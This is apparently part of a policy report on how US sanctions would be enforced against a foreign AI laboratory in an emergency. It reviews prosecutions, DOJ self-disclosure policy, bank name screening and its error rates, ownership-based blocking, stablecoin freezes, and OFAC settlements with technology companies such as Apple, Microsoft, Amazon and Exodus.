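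Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, matched buyers with sellers automatically, so no employee had to approve any single trade. The company knew that it had many users in both the United States and Iran, and therefore that its matching engine would pair some of them, which would make the American customers break US sanctions. According to the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Binance admitted that it wilfully caused more than $898 million of these trades between January 2018 and May 2022. A cloud provider would be in a similar position if it knew that its automatic sign-up system was renting servers to barred customers and left the system running.

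Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating IEEPA and to offences involving money laundering controls and registration. It agreed to forfeit $2,510,650,588 and pay a criminal fine of $1,805,475,575, a total of $4,316,126,163. The Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023) reported that OFAC's share of the wider settlement was $968 million. That total and the other agencies' settlements overlap, because the Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion towards them.

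Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to causing the company to fail to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, not to a sanctions crime, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao*. A judge sentenced him to four months in prison in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Executives might reasonably notice that his sentence was far below the 20-year maximum.

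Roman Storm's case is harder for prosecutors. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. North Korea's Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation under US sanctions, used Tornado Cash to launder hundreds of millions of dollars stolen in the 2022 Ronin hack. The Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* describes trial evidence that Storm kept providing the service after the FBI publicly blamed Lazarus for the theft, and that he and his co-founders made more than $12 million from the business.

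On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries at most five years in prison. It deadlocked on the other two counts, conspiracy to commit money laundering and conspiracy to violate IEEPA, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Because a deadlock is not an acquittal, prosecutors could try him again on those counts. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, reported that in March 2026 they asked for a retrial on both counts that October. The judge has since moved the retrial to 26 April 2027. Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending in August 2026, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

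The jury gave no reasons, but Storm's conduct differed from that of Griffith, who chose to fly to Pyongyang, and Binance, which could have blocked its Iranian users. Storm had helped write software that carried out transfers automatically. An appeals court had also overturned the sanctions on Tornado Cash before the trial. Until a jury or an appeals court settles the sanctions count, a developer who publishes an AI model and later learns that a blocked laboratory is using it cannot be sure where criminal liability begins.

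### What a company gains by confessing

On 10 March 2026, the Department of Justice adopted a department-wide policy for companies that report their own crimes. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as pervasive misconduct or a recent criminal record. The company must still hand over what it made from the crime and compensate any victims, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). It must also report the misconduct before the department knows about it and before exposure is imminent. If a whistleblower reports it first, the company can still qualify by reporting within a reasonable time, no later than 120 days afterwards.

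A company that reports too late, or whose offence is too serious for this treatment, can still get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75% below the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. A company that does not report but eventually cooperates can have its fine reduced by up to 50%.

Binance's fine gives an idea of how much timely disclosure can save a company. Binance did not disclose its conduct in time and received 20% off the bottom of the guideline range, which implies a starting figure of about $2.26 billion. A reduction of 50 to 75% from that figure would have left a fine of between $564 million and $1.13 billion. A decision not to prosecute would have removed the fine but not the $2.5 billion forfeiture, and prosecutors might well have considered Binance's misconduct too pervasive to make that decision.

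For sanctions crimes, the company has to report to the department's National Security Division. Baker McKenzie warns that a company that tells only OFAC or BIS gets no credit in a criminal case, although Debevoise notes that the policy allows exceptions when a company reports to a regulator in good faith. The division's earlier policy normally offered a non-prosecution agreement and no fine, so the main improvement is that a qualifying company can now expect to avoid the agreement as well.

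In April, Covington & Burling lawyers Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) doubted in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* that the division would be this lenient in practice. They counted only four public resolutions under the division's own policies in a decade. The two organizations that had avoided charges under the division's general discretion were largely victims of fraud by their own employees.

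Two cases since then suggest that the offer is real. In June, Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under the new policy, after agreeing to pay $36 million in an export control case involving exports to the Chinese company Huawei (Law360, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*). In October, Extreme Networks resolved an investigation into sales of networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer owned by a sanctioned entity. It had come forward because press coverage was imminent, which was too late to avoid a non-prosecution agreement. It paid a fine of $487,860.92 and forfeited the same amount (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement*, 2026). Including OFAC's penalty, it paid more than $2.5 million in total (Appel, *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged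 sanctions violations*, 2026).

Whether to report a violation is less obvious for an intermediary that thinks it made an honest mistake. An honest mistake is not a crime, and reporting it to the National Security Division invites prosecutors to check whether it was honest. But if the intermediary doesn't report and its emails later show that a manager knew about the violation, it may have lost the chance to avoid charges. During an AI emergency, its lawyers would have to work out what each employee knew while those employees were still finding and closing accounts.

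### What prosecutors can do within days

All three prosecutions took far longer than an AI crisis might last. The table shows how long each took to go from the conduct to public charges and then to an outcome.

| Case | Conduct | Delay until public charges | Delay until an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith | Conference in April 2019 | 7 months | 3 years until sentencing |
| Binance | Iranian trades from January 2018 to May 2022 | 18 months after the last trades, almost 6 years after the first | Guilty plea on the day the charges became public |
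| Storm | Laundering of the Ronin money from spring 2022 | About 16 months | More than 3 years until the verdict; about 5 years until the retrial on the sanctions count |

Griffith's case was the quickest to reach a charge, and the State Department had known beforehand that he wanted to go. The Department of Justice (2019) announced his arrest on a criminal complaint, a sworn statement of the evidence that lets prosecutors act before a grand jury indicts. In an emergency, prosecutors could prepare a complaint in a day or two. But even after an executive is arrested, someone at the company still has to close the customer's account or shut down the server.

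Search and seizure warrants are more useful. A judge can issue one within hours if there is probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction. Agents could obtain a suspect customer's records from a cloud provider, take computers that hold evidence, or seize money and website addresses connected with the crime. In June 2021, for example, the Justice Department seized 33 website addresses that an Iranian state broadcasting group was using without an OFAC licence, eight months after OFAC had put the group on the SDN List. Several of the sites soon reappeared at Iranian addresses.

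Seizing the right servers would stop whatever was running on them. But a large training run can occupy thousands of machines in a data centre that also serves other customers, and agents would need the provider to tell them which machines to take. A cooperative provider could switch off the job itself. Seizure therefore helps most when a provider refuses, and it does nothing about copies of the model abroad.

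The threat of prison probably matters more before the crisis than during it. A company might treat a civil penalty as a business expense, but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat is much weaker against people outside the United States. Prosecutors charged Storm's co-founder Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, on the day of Storm's arrest, and his case was still open when the jury reached its verdict on Storm two years later.

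### A cloud executive who delays

Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday the president bans US companies from supplying computing power to a foreign AI laboratory, effective immediately. The laboratory rents servers from an American cloud provider under its own name and may be renting more through resellers. By 10 a.m. the provider's lawyers have sent the order to the executive in charge.

The provider is already violating the order at 9 a.m. and could owe a civil penalty, but the executive has committed no crime because nobody has told her about the ban. After 10 a.m. she knows that serving the named account is illegal. If she orders her staff to close it and they need three hours to do it safely, a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a jury that she chose to break the law. Her staff could take days to trace the reseller accounts without creating criminal liability, as long as they are really looking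 and close each account once they link it to the laboratory.

Suppose instead that the laboratory's training run will finish on Thursday, and she leaves the account open until then to keep a valuable customer. Her violation is wilful, even if she thinks the order is foolish and expects a court to overturn it. If she tells her staff not to ask who is behind the resellers, prosecutors could argue wilful blindness for those accounts as well. Colleagues who knowingly agree to the delay could face conspiracy charges.

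She might have a better reason to wait if a hospital uses the laboratory's model and would lose it without warning. She could ask OFAC for a licence to keep that service running, but she would not be allowed to run it while OFAC considered the request, and the application would prove that she knew about the ban. Prosecutors have wide discretion and might well decide not to charge her, but they are unlikely to promise that before she has to act. Her lawyers would probably tell her to cut the hospital off and apply for the licence afterwards.

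## How do banks and payment firms stop a forbidden payment, and how fast?

Banks stop forbidden payments mainly by checking the names of their customers, and of the people those customers pay, against government lists. When OFAC adds a name, a well-prepared bank can freeze that party's account the same day. Many firms take several days, though, and the owner may need only a few hours to move the money. Banks are worse at catching unlisted companies that a listed party owns, and they can rarely tell from a payment what the money is for.

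A recent AI-related sanctions listing shows what a bank has to do. On 19 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies them as Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that gave the start-up seed money for a stake; two funds that MiraclePlus manages; and Zhiyuan, which one of those funds wholly owns.

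The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), not an emergency order under IEEPA, but a bank has to do much the same work under either statute. The State Department had first used PAIPA in February, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes.

### From the notice to a frozen account

The bank first has to load the new names into its screening software, often through a vendor that collects sanctions lists. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) added the October names to the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, a separate list on which OFAC chooses restrictions for each party, such as a ban on large loans. For the two MiraclePlus funds it chose several, including a full block on their property. A bank that loaded only the SDN List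 would have missed parties whose money it had to freeze.

Firms do make mistakes of this kind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 of them since 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that some firms or their vendors had omitted whole categories of names from their screening, and that some firms could not show that senior managers had recently reviewed that decision.

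Once the bank has loaded the data, its software compares the new names with those of all existing customers. It also checks payments in transit, because a US bank in the middle of an international wire may have neither the sender nor the recipient as a customer. If a name is close enough to a listed one, the software raises an alert and normally holds the payment. An employee then compares other details with the OFAC entry. The entries for the two funds include their Chinese names, address, founding dates, company registration numbers and aliases such as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund I".

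Even when the match is real, the payment may be lawful. OFAC issued two general licences with the October listing, one of which gives people time to end their dealings with listed entities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that this licence runs until 19 January 2027 and covers MiraclePlus, the three related entities and certain companies they majority-own, but not Ding's start-up. An American company could therefore pay MiraclePlus in November to settle an old contract, but not to begin a new one. Both payments would carry the same names, so the reviewer would need to see the contract.

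If a blocked party has an interest in a payment and no licence or exemption applies, the bank puts the money in a frozen account. OFAC's *Reports on rejected transactions* covers payments that are forbidden but don't have to be frozen, such as those for banned cloud services to Russia. The bank refuses these payments, and the sender keeps the money.

The 10-business-day deadline for reporting blocked property also applies to refused payments, and the bank must attach copies of the payment instructions or other supporting documents, according to OFAC. A bank that froze a MiraclePlus account on the day of the notice had until 2 November to report it. OFAC also requires an annual report on all blocked property a bank holds.

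### The first few hours

The target of a listing can read OFAC's notice as soon as the banks can. IANS published its story on the October sanctions at 1:40 p.m. Washington time, while American banks were still open.

In 2020 MidFirst, an American bank, took about two weeks to block the accounts of two newly sanctioned customers. OFAC added them to the SDN List at 12:36 p.m. on 21 September. Between 2 p.m. and 5:48 p.m. the bank processed five transactions for them, worth $604,000. Two of these, worth $400,000, only moved money between one customer's own accounts at the bank. Over the next two weeks MidFirst processed another 29 transactions, worth $9,879.02, before it learned of the listing and blocked the accounts (OFAC, 2022).

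MidFirst thought its vendor checked all its customers against the list every day. The vendor ran daily checks only on new customers and those who had changed their name or address, and checked the whole customer base once a month. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation without a fine.

If MidFirst had rescreened all its customers daily, that night's check would have stopped less than 2% of the money, because the rest had moved by early evening. To stop the rest, the bank would have had to load the new names and rescreen its customers within about an hour and a half of the notice. After the incident, MidFirst set up a process to rescreen all its customers whenever OFAC changed the list.

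Many firms are slower. In the FCA's review, about two-thirds loaded list changes within a day of notification, and 76% screened names daily. About 44% took one working day or less on average to resolve a name alert, but more than a quarter took three to five days. A firm that loads the list a day after the notice, rescreens overnight and needs four days to resolve the alert would take almost a week to reach a decision.

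The harm from a delayed review depends on what the firm does in the meantime. A bank can hold a wire during the review, so delay mostly inconveniences lawful customers. But an account stays usable unless the bank restricts it as soon as the alert appears, and the FCA found that some firms did not do this. In one case, a retail bank had identified a customer whose assets it had to freeze, but staff only put a marker on the account and did not cancel the debit card. A card payment and an internal transfer went through.

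The authorities may not hear about such failures for months. In 2025, British firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected breach after identifying it. An agency managing an AI emergency could not wait for these reports to learn whether its order was working, so it would have to call the banks.

### Why most alerts are false

Screening software has to allow for misspellings and different ways of writing a name. One common method counts how many letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. The name of a hypothetical Shanghai Zhixuan Technology Co Ltd would differ from that of Ding's start-up by one character in 34, a 97% match. Different Chinese characters can also have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so the names of two unrelated companies can match perfectly.

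Blocked parties also make so few payments that even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank screens a million payments a day, of which 10 involve a blocked party. Its software catches 90% of the forbidden payments and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the lawful ones:

- Real alerts: 90% of 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.5% of 999,990 = about 5,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 5,009 = about 0.2%, or one in 557

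At five minutes per alert, the bank would need 52 people working eight-hour days, and nearly all of them would spend the day clearing innocent customers. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alerts, but the bank would then miss more of the 10 forbidden payments. Wrongly refusing a payment usually costs the bank less than letting a forbidden one through, so it has good reason to accept the false alerts.

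The FCA's tests of screening systems produced much better figures. When the tested name exactly matched a name on the UK list, 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party, and when the name was slightly different, 75% did. But according to the trade association UK Finance, firms ran an artificial data set through their own systems for these tests. Sanctioned names are bound to be far more common in such a set than in real payments. The percentages also leave out any sanctioned name that raised no alert.

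Names were missed because some systems ignored one-word names or names containing digits by default, and others failed without an alert when a name exceeded their character limit. Zhiyuan's full English name has 79 characters, so such a limit could matter for the October listing.

True matches are extremely rare. Among firms that told the FCA they screened their customers repeatedly, 95% had found no true customer match since 2022, and 98% had found none among their payments. Most of these firms probably have no sanctioned customers, but a firm whose system missed true matches would also report finding none.

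AI may reduce false alerts. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists and created close variations of each. Some variations referred to the same party, such as "Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited", and others to a different one, such as "Haven Banking Co." Traditional screening methods gave both kinds similar scores on average. Large language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best traditional method and detected 11% more true matches.

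The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using traditional software for the easy comparisons and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. If a model reviewed only the 5,000 false alerts in the example above and removed 92% of them, the bank would still have 400 false alerts, or about 44 for every real one, which a small team could manage. But the study compared pairs of names and addresses from ten Western countries, and did not test a live payment system or romanised Chinese names.

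### Companies that OFAC has not named

Better name matching does not help banks identify a company that is blocked under the 50 Percent Rule only because of who owns it. Since OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), banks have had to add together the shares held by all of a company's blocked owners.

Zhiyuan would have been blocked even if the government had not named it, because one of the two MiraclePlus funds owns all of it. Naming it let banks find it by name. The funds might have remained free to do business if the government had listed only MiraclePlus, which manages them. The 50 Percent Rule depends on ownership alone, and a manager can control a fund while owning very little of it.

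The rule also applies down a chain of companies. Suppose the two funds own 30% and 25% of a Chinese robotics start-up, which owns half of a subsidiary in Singapore. The start-up is blocked because the funds together own 55% of it, and the subsidiary is blocked because the blocked start-up owns half of it, even though the funds' indirect share is only 27.5%. If the subsidiary pays an American cloud provider, the bank's software will find no match for either name.

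The bank would need the shareholder records of both companies to catch this payment. It can demand these from its own customers, but if the subsidiary has its account in Singapore, the US bank handling the wire has to rely on the subsidiary's bank or on commercial ownership databases. In the FCA's review, firms struggled to trace ownership through several layers of companies, and some kept private lists of businesses they suspected belonged to sanctioned people.

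Owners can also change the records. If one fund transferred a tenth of the start-up to a friend, the blocked share would fall to 45% on paper. The law firm Davis Polk describes OFAC guidance on such sham transactions, in which blocked people use trusts and other opaque structures to hide a continuing interest. A bank that notices a sale lowering the blocked share just after a sanctions listing should ask who bought the shares and whether they really paid for them.

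### Wires, cards, instant payments and stablecoins

How much time a bank has to ask such questions depends on the kind of payment.

| Payment | Who can stop it | Time for a person to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | The sender's bank, the recipient's bank or a bank in between | Hours or days, while the payment waits |
| Card | The cardholder's bank, the merchant's bank or the card network | Almost none at the time of purchase |
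| Instant payment | The sender's or recipient's bank | Seconds, unless the system allows a delay |
| Stablecoin | The issuer, or an exchange holding the tokens | Usually none before the transfer, but the issuer can freeze the tokens afterwards |

Wire transfers are the easiest payments to control. International dollar payments usually pass through an American bank, even when both parties are foreign, and that bank can ask the sender's bank for more information before deciding whether to let the payment through.

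For card payments, banks do most of the screening before any purchase. The cardholder's bank screens the cardholder, and the merchant's bank screens the merchant. If OFAC blocked an AI developer that sold subscriptions, the developer's bank could stop all its card income at once by closing its merchant account. It is much harder to stop a blocked customer from subscribing to an American AI service with a foreign bank's card, because the AI company may receive little more than a card number and whatever name the customer typed in.

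Instant payments reach the recipient within seconds at any time of day. In guidance from September 2022, OFAC let each bank decide whether and how to screen them, based on its own risks. It considers domestic systems safer, because American banks at both ends should already have checked their customers. It also encourages the designers of these systems to let banks take a suspicious payment out of the automatic process and exchange messages about it. OFAC warns that without these features, banks may let payments through without enough information or stop many lawful ones.

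A 2024 EU regulation on instant euro payments requires banks to check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day and immediately after a new listing, rather than during each payment. This prevents false alerts from interrupting ten-second transfers, but if a bank is slow to rescreen its customers after a listing, no later check will catch a forbidden payment.

Stablecoins are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. They move between addresses on a shared ledger without passing through a bank. Large issuers can generally freeze their tokens at any address, wherever the holder lives, whereas a US bank can only stop money that passes through it.

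The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 to regulate stablecoin issuers, turns this ability into a legal duty (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, and OFAC proposed detailed rules in April 2026 and took comments until 9 June (FinCEN and OFAC, 2026). The proposal would require issuers to maintain the technical means to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* notes that the rules would be the first to require a specific category of US person to maintain a sanctions compliance programme.

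Stablecoin issuers would have to be able to freeze tokens held by people they have never identified. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes proposed controls that cover a token from its creation through later trading, but the customer checks generally apply only to people who deal directly with the issuer. The issuer knows other holders only by their wallet addresses. OFAC's October entries for the two MiraclePlus funds list no wallet addresses, so an issuer would have to find out for itself whether the funds held any of its tokens.

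A freeze on tokens usually takes effect within minutes after the issuer sends the instruction. The longer delays come before that, while the issuer links an address to a blocked party and approves the freeze. Some issuers have required several people to approve a freeze on the public ledger, so a holder who watches the ledger can see the first approval and move the tokens before the last one.

The holder can also swap stablecoins for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. The exchange that makes the swap may then be the only company able to stop it. ShapeShift, an exchange run from Denver, had no sanctions programme between 2016 and 2018. DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) reports that ShapeShift processed more than $12.5 million in transactions for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, although it could have worked out where they were from their internet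 addresses, which it had. ShapeShift introduced controls only after OFAC sent it a subpoena, and settled 17,183 apparent violations for $750,000 in 2025.

### What a bank can tell about AI

An AI order could name a laboratory or forbid an activity, such as training models above a certain size for foreign customers. Banks are reasonably well equipped to block payments to a named laboratory, but not payments for a forbidden activity. A payment message contains the names of the parties, an amount and perhaps a short description. If a company in Singapore pays an American cloud provider $2 million for "IT services", the bank cannot tell whether the company bought a training run, a year of website hosting or storage for hospital records.

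Banks already have this problem with trade sanctions, which often forbid an activity or a type of goods. The FCA found that firms' controls for trade sanctions were less developed than those for financial sanctions, and that payment messages do not always show a link to forbidden activity. One British bank processed a payment for controlled goods that ended up in Russia. A logistics company in a third country had hidden the destination, and the bank discovered this only when a later payment between the same parties triggered an alert and staff looked back through the records.

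A bank could look for similar patterns in AI, such as a small software company that suddenly spends millions on servers, or several new companies that pay the same cloud provider from related accounts. Some British firms already search the description field for high-risk goods, and a bank could add the names of AI chips. But many lawful start-ups also spend heavily on computing, and anyone trying to evade the order can leave the chips out of the description.

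Blocking a payment also does not immediately stop the computers. Many cloud customers pay each month for servers they have already used, and others pay far in advance. If a bank blocks the payment for October's bill in November, a training run can continue until the cloud provider acts. The bank might not report the payment to OFAC for another 10 business days, and the run could be over by then.

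Banks may be more useful for finding the other companies involved. A laboratory's past payments could show which cloud providers, resellers and chip suppliers it uses, and the president can demand those records under IEEPA. Officials who obtained them on the first day of an emergency would know which companies to call.

### Dropping whole groups of customers

A bank that cannot tell lawful customers from forbidden ones may refuse to serve either, a practice banks call de-risking. The Treasury Department's 2023 de-risking strategy found that the practice mostly affected smaller money-transfer companies, charities working in high-risk countries and foreign banks that send few payments through the United States. The main reason was profit, since these customers bring in little revenue and are expensive to check.

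De-risking can mean delaying a customer's transfers rather than closing the account. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profit groups, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported banking problems. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. A delay can still seriously harm a charity that has to buy food or medicine, or a start-up that has to pay its staff.

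Payment firms also cut off other intermediaries. The FCA describes a payment firm that found money from sanctioned Russian banks arriving through several payment processors. The firm blocked the processors, which was probably the quickest way to stop the money, but any lawful customers who used them would have lost that route too.

The October listing could have a similar effect on Chinese AI start-ups. MiraclePlus runs a start-up incubator, and incubators typically take small stakes in many companies. A start-up in which it holds 7% is not blocked unless other blocked parties bring the total to half. To confirm this, a bank would have to obtain the start-up's shareholder list and check it again after every funding round. For a small account, asking the customer to leave may well be cheaper than making these checks.

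The start-up would have few ways to object. If a bank freezes money because of mistaken identity, it can release the money and report the error, or ask OFAC to approve the release. Only the bank can ask for that approval, so the customer has to persuade the bank or apply to OFAC for a specific licence. Neither route helps a start-up whose account the bank has closed rather than frozen, because there is no frozen money to release.

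## How have technology companies carried out earlier orders?

Technology companies check their customers against the same sanctions lists that banks use, but several of the largest have served listed people for years without noticing. They have acted much faster when an order named a single product and set a deadline. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores about an hour before a ban took effect.

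The most detailed accounts of the failures come from OFAC's settlements with five companies. OFAC calls the failures "apparent violations" because the companies settled without a final ruling on whether they broke the law.

### A blocked developer in the App Store

SIS, a Slovenian software company, sold apps through Apple's App Store. On 24 February 2015 OFAC put SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on the SDN List as drug traffickers. Apple screened its developers against the new names the same day and found no match, because its software treated "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, as different from "SIS d.o.o.", the name OFAC had listed ("d.o.o." is the ordinary Slovenian suffix for a limited company).

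Apple had other ways to find SIS. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple had an address for SIS that matched the one on the list. It also had Stjepanovic's full name, but it screened only the people registered as developers, and he was registered as an account administrator.

SIS then passed its apps on. In April 2015 Apple transferred some of them to a company only a few weeks old. In September the owner of a third company took over the rest, along with SIS's App Store account, and replaced SIS's bank details with his own. No Apple employee reviewed either change. Apple found the match in February 2017, after improving its software, and stopped paying the SIS account, but it kept paying the company that had received the first apps. The apparent violations ended on 9 May 2017, more than two years after the listing.

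Apple itself disclosed the case and settled for $466,912. The legal basis was a drug-trafficking statute, the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, but blocking under it works much as it does under IEEPA. A blocked AI developer could transfer its app to a new company in the same way. An app store that tracks only sellers would then fail to connect the app to the blocked developer, even though the app had hardly changed.

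### Airline messages through Atlanta

SITA, a Swiss company that runs communications and IT systems for airlines, had five customers that OFAC put on the SDN List under its counter-terrorism programme, including Iran's Mahan Air and Syrian Arab Airlines. SITA responded to each listing by ending many of the services it knew fell under US jurisdiction, such as Mahan's ticketing and e-commerce, but it kept providing three others.

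SITA's apparent sanctions violations involved three services. One was a messaging service that airlines use to order fuel and maintenance, which passed some messages through a switch in Atlanta. The others were American-made software for check-in and baggage, and a system for tracing lost luggage hosted on servers in the United States. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for February 26, 2020* (2020) lists 9,256 apparent violations between April 2013 and February 2018, worth about $2.4 million. SITA had not disclosed them and settled for $7,829,640, or about $850 per transaction, compared with an average transaction value of about $260.

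Bloomberg Law's *OFAC $7.8M Settlement With Swiss Company Expands Tech Enforcement* attributes OFAC's jurisdiction to the location of the computers. By that reasoning, a European AI company with no American staff could break US sanctions by answering a blocked customer's requests from a data centre in Virginia. A large technology company could also easily repeat SITA's mistake of responding piecemeal, because one customer may use dozens of its products, each with a different team, and closing the main account may leave others open.

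### Orders to "Yalta, Krimea"

Amazon's screening software sometimes missed violations that were evident from what customers entered in their orders. It did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common spelling. It also missed orders to Iranian embassies in other countries. OFAC (2020) found that in several hundred cases the software failed to flag correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN List.

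These failures lasted from November 2011 to October 2018. The goods were mostly cheap consumer products worth about $269,000 in total, and Amazon disclosed the sales itself, so it paid only $134,523, half the goods' value. The statutory maximum penalty was just over $1 billion.

A paperwork mistake also turned some lawful sales into apparent violations. When the US government banned trade with Crimea in December 2014, OFAC issued a general licence that gave companies until 1 February 2015 to wind down their business there. They had to report the transactions within 10 days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 on time and another 362 long afterwards, and OFAC treated the licence as void for the late ones. Under an AI order with a wind-down licence, a cloud provider could end up in apparent violation in the same way if it stopped serving a laboratory on schedule but miscounted its last invoices.

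### Microsoft's resellers

Microsoft often did not know who was using its software. In Russia it sold bulk licences through resellers, which negotiated the final price with the customer and collected the money. In some sales programmes, Microsoft did not get full information about the customer from the reseller or any other source. Customers relied on Microsoft's servers in the United States and Ireland to download and activate the software, so Microsoft was providing them with a service even when it did not know who they were.

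Microsoft's screening had other gaps even when it knew who the customer was. According to OFAC (2023), it did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases, or look for companies that were blocked only because of their owners. It also did not search for sanctioned names in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China supplied their details in those scripts. When OFAC changed its sanctions list, Microsoft was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers.

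Some employees seem to have evaded the checks on purpose. After OFAC listed the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening rejected a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary. Staff at Microsoft Russia then arranged the orders under a pseudonym.

Microsoft found apparent sanctions violations in an internal review and disclosed them. OFAC counted 1,339 between July 2012 and April 2019, worth $12.1 million and benefiting more than 100 blocked parties. Microsoft settled with OFAC for $2,980,265.86 and separately with BIS over related export control violations. It also restricted software it had already delivered by deactivating the blocked customers' licence keys. An AI company can do the same with API keys, but if it sells through a reseller, it would probably have to know which keys belonged to which customer.

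### Advice from the support desk

Exodus, a Nebraska company, makes free software, called a wallet, for storing and exchanging cryptocurrency. Its terms of use barred people in embargoed countries, but for most of the period between October 2017 and January 2019 it had no practical way to enforce this rule, and it had not trained its support staff about it. On 254 occasions during that period, support staff helped users who had said they were in Iran.

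In 2018 one of the exchanges connected to the wallet began blocking Iranian internet addresses. Exodus's chief executive told a colleague that the exchange was probably doing this to comply with US sanctions, and Exodus's support staff came to believe the same. On 12 occasions they told an Iranian user that the exchange was closed to Iranians for legal reasons, then recommended getting around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

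OFAC (2025) counted each support contact as a violation. The 242 ordinary violations added $1,000 each to the base penalty, while the 12 egregious ones added the statutory maximum each and together made up about 95% of the total. Exodus had not disclosed any of this and settled for $3,103,360, including $630,000 to go towards better compliance. AI companies also have support staff whose usual answer to a connection problem may be to try a VPN. If nobody tells them about a new order, they could keep giving that answer to the people the order was meant to exclude.

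### Information the companies already had

| Company | Service | What failed | Duration | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Apple | Selling a listed developer's apps | Name matching; no review when apps changed hands | 2 years 2 months | $466,912 |
| SITA | Airline messaging, check-in and baggage systems | Ended some services but not others | 4 years 10 months | $7,829,640 |
| Amazon | Online retail | Did not flag obvious names and addresses | 6 years 11 months | $134,523 |
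| Microsoft | Software licences sold through resellers | Customers unknown; late and incomplete screening | 6 years 9 months | $2,980,266 |
| Exodus | Customer support | No location checks or staff training | 1 year 3 months | $3,103,360 |

In most of these cases the company already had the information it needed. Apple had the right address, Amazon had the shipping label, Exodus's users said where they were, and SITA knew that its customers were sanctioned. Only Microsoft, in its sales through resellers, clearly needed information from someone else. Companies could therefore achieve much of the improvement in compliance by searching their own records properly, which is cheaper than investigating every customer.

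The penalties probably did little to speed this up, since Amazon settled 21 months after the conduct ended and Exodus nearly seven years after. The amounts also had little to do with company size. Exodus, which OFAC described as small at the time, paid 23 times as much as Amazon, mainly because of 12 support conversations and its failure to disclose.

These five cases show that a screening failure can last for years, even at a company with many lawyers and engineers. They cannot show how often screening fails, because settlements are a biased sample: OFAC doesn't publish a report when a company finds a listed customer on the first day and closes the account.

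### Funnull: accounts still open five weeks later

The sanctions on Funnull Technology let outsiders check compliance by many technology companies at once. Funnull, based in the Philippines, provided hosting services to hundreds of thousands of websites involved in cryptocurrency investment scams. OFAC sanctioned the company and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May 2025. *US Sanctions Funnull Technology for Facilitating ‘Pig Butchering’ Scams* (Apostol, 2025) gives the legal basis as Executive Order 13694, an order on cyberattacks issued under IEEPA.

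OFAC's sanctions notice gave Liu's date of birth and two of his nicknames, "XXL4" and "Nice Lizhi". Five weeks later, on 3 July, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Liu still had accounts at Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. His LinkedIn account, which had shown his real birthday, had disappeared only that morning. His PayPal and GitHub accounts used nicknames from the notice.

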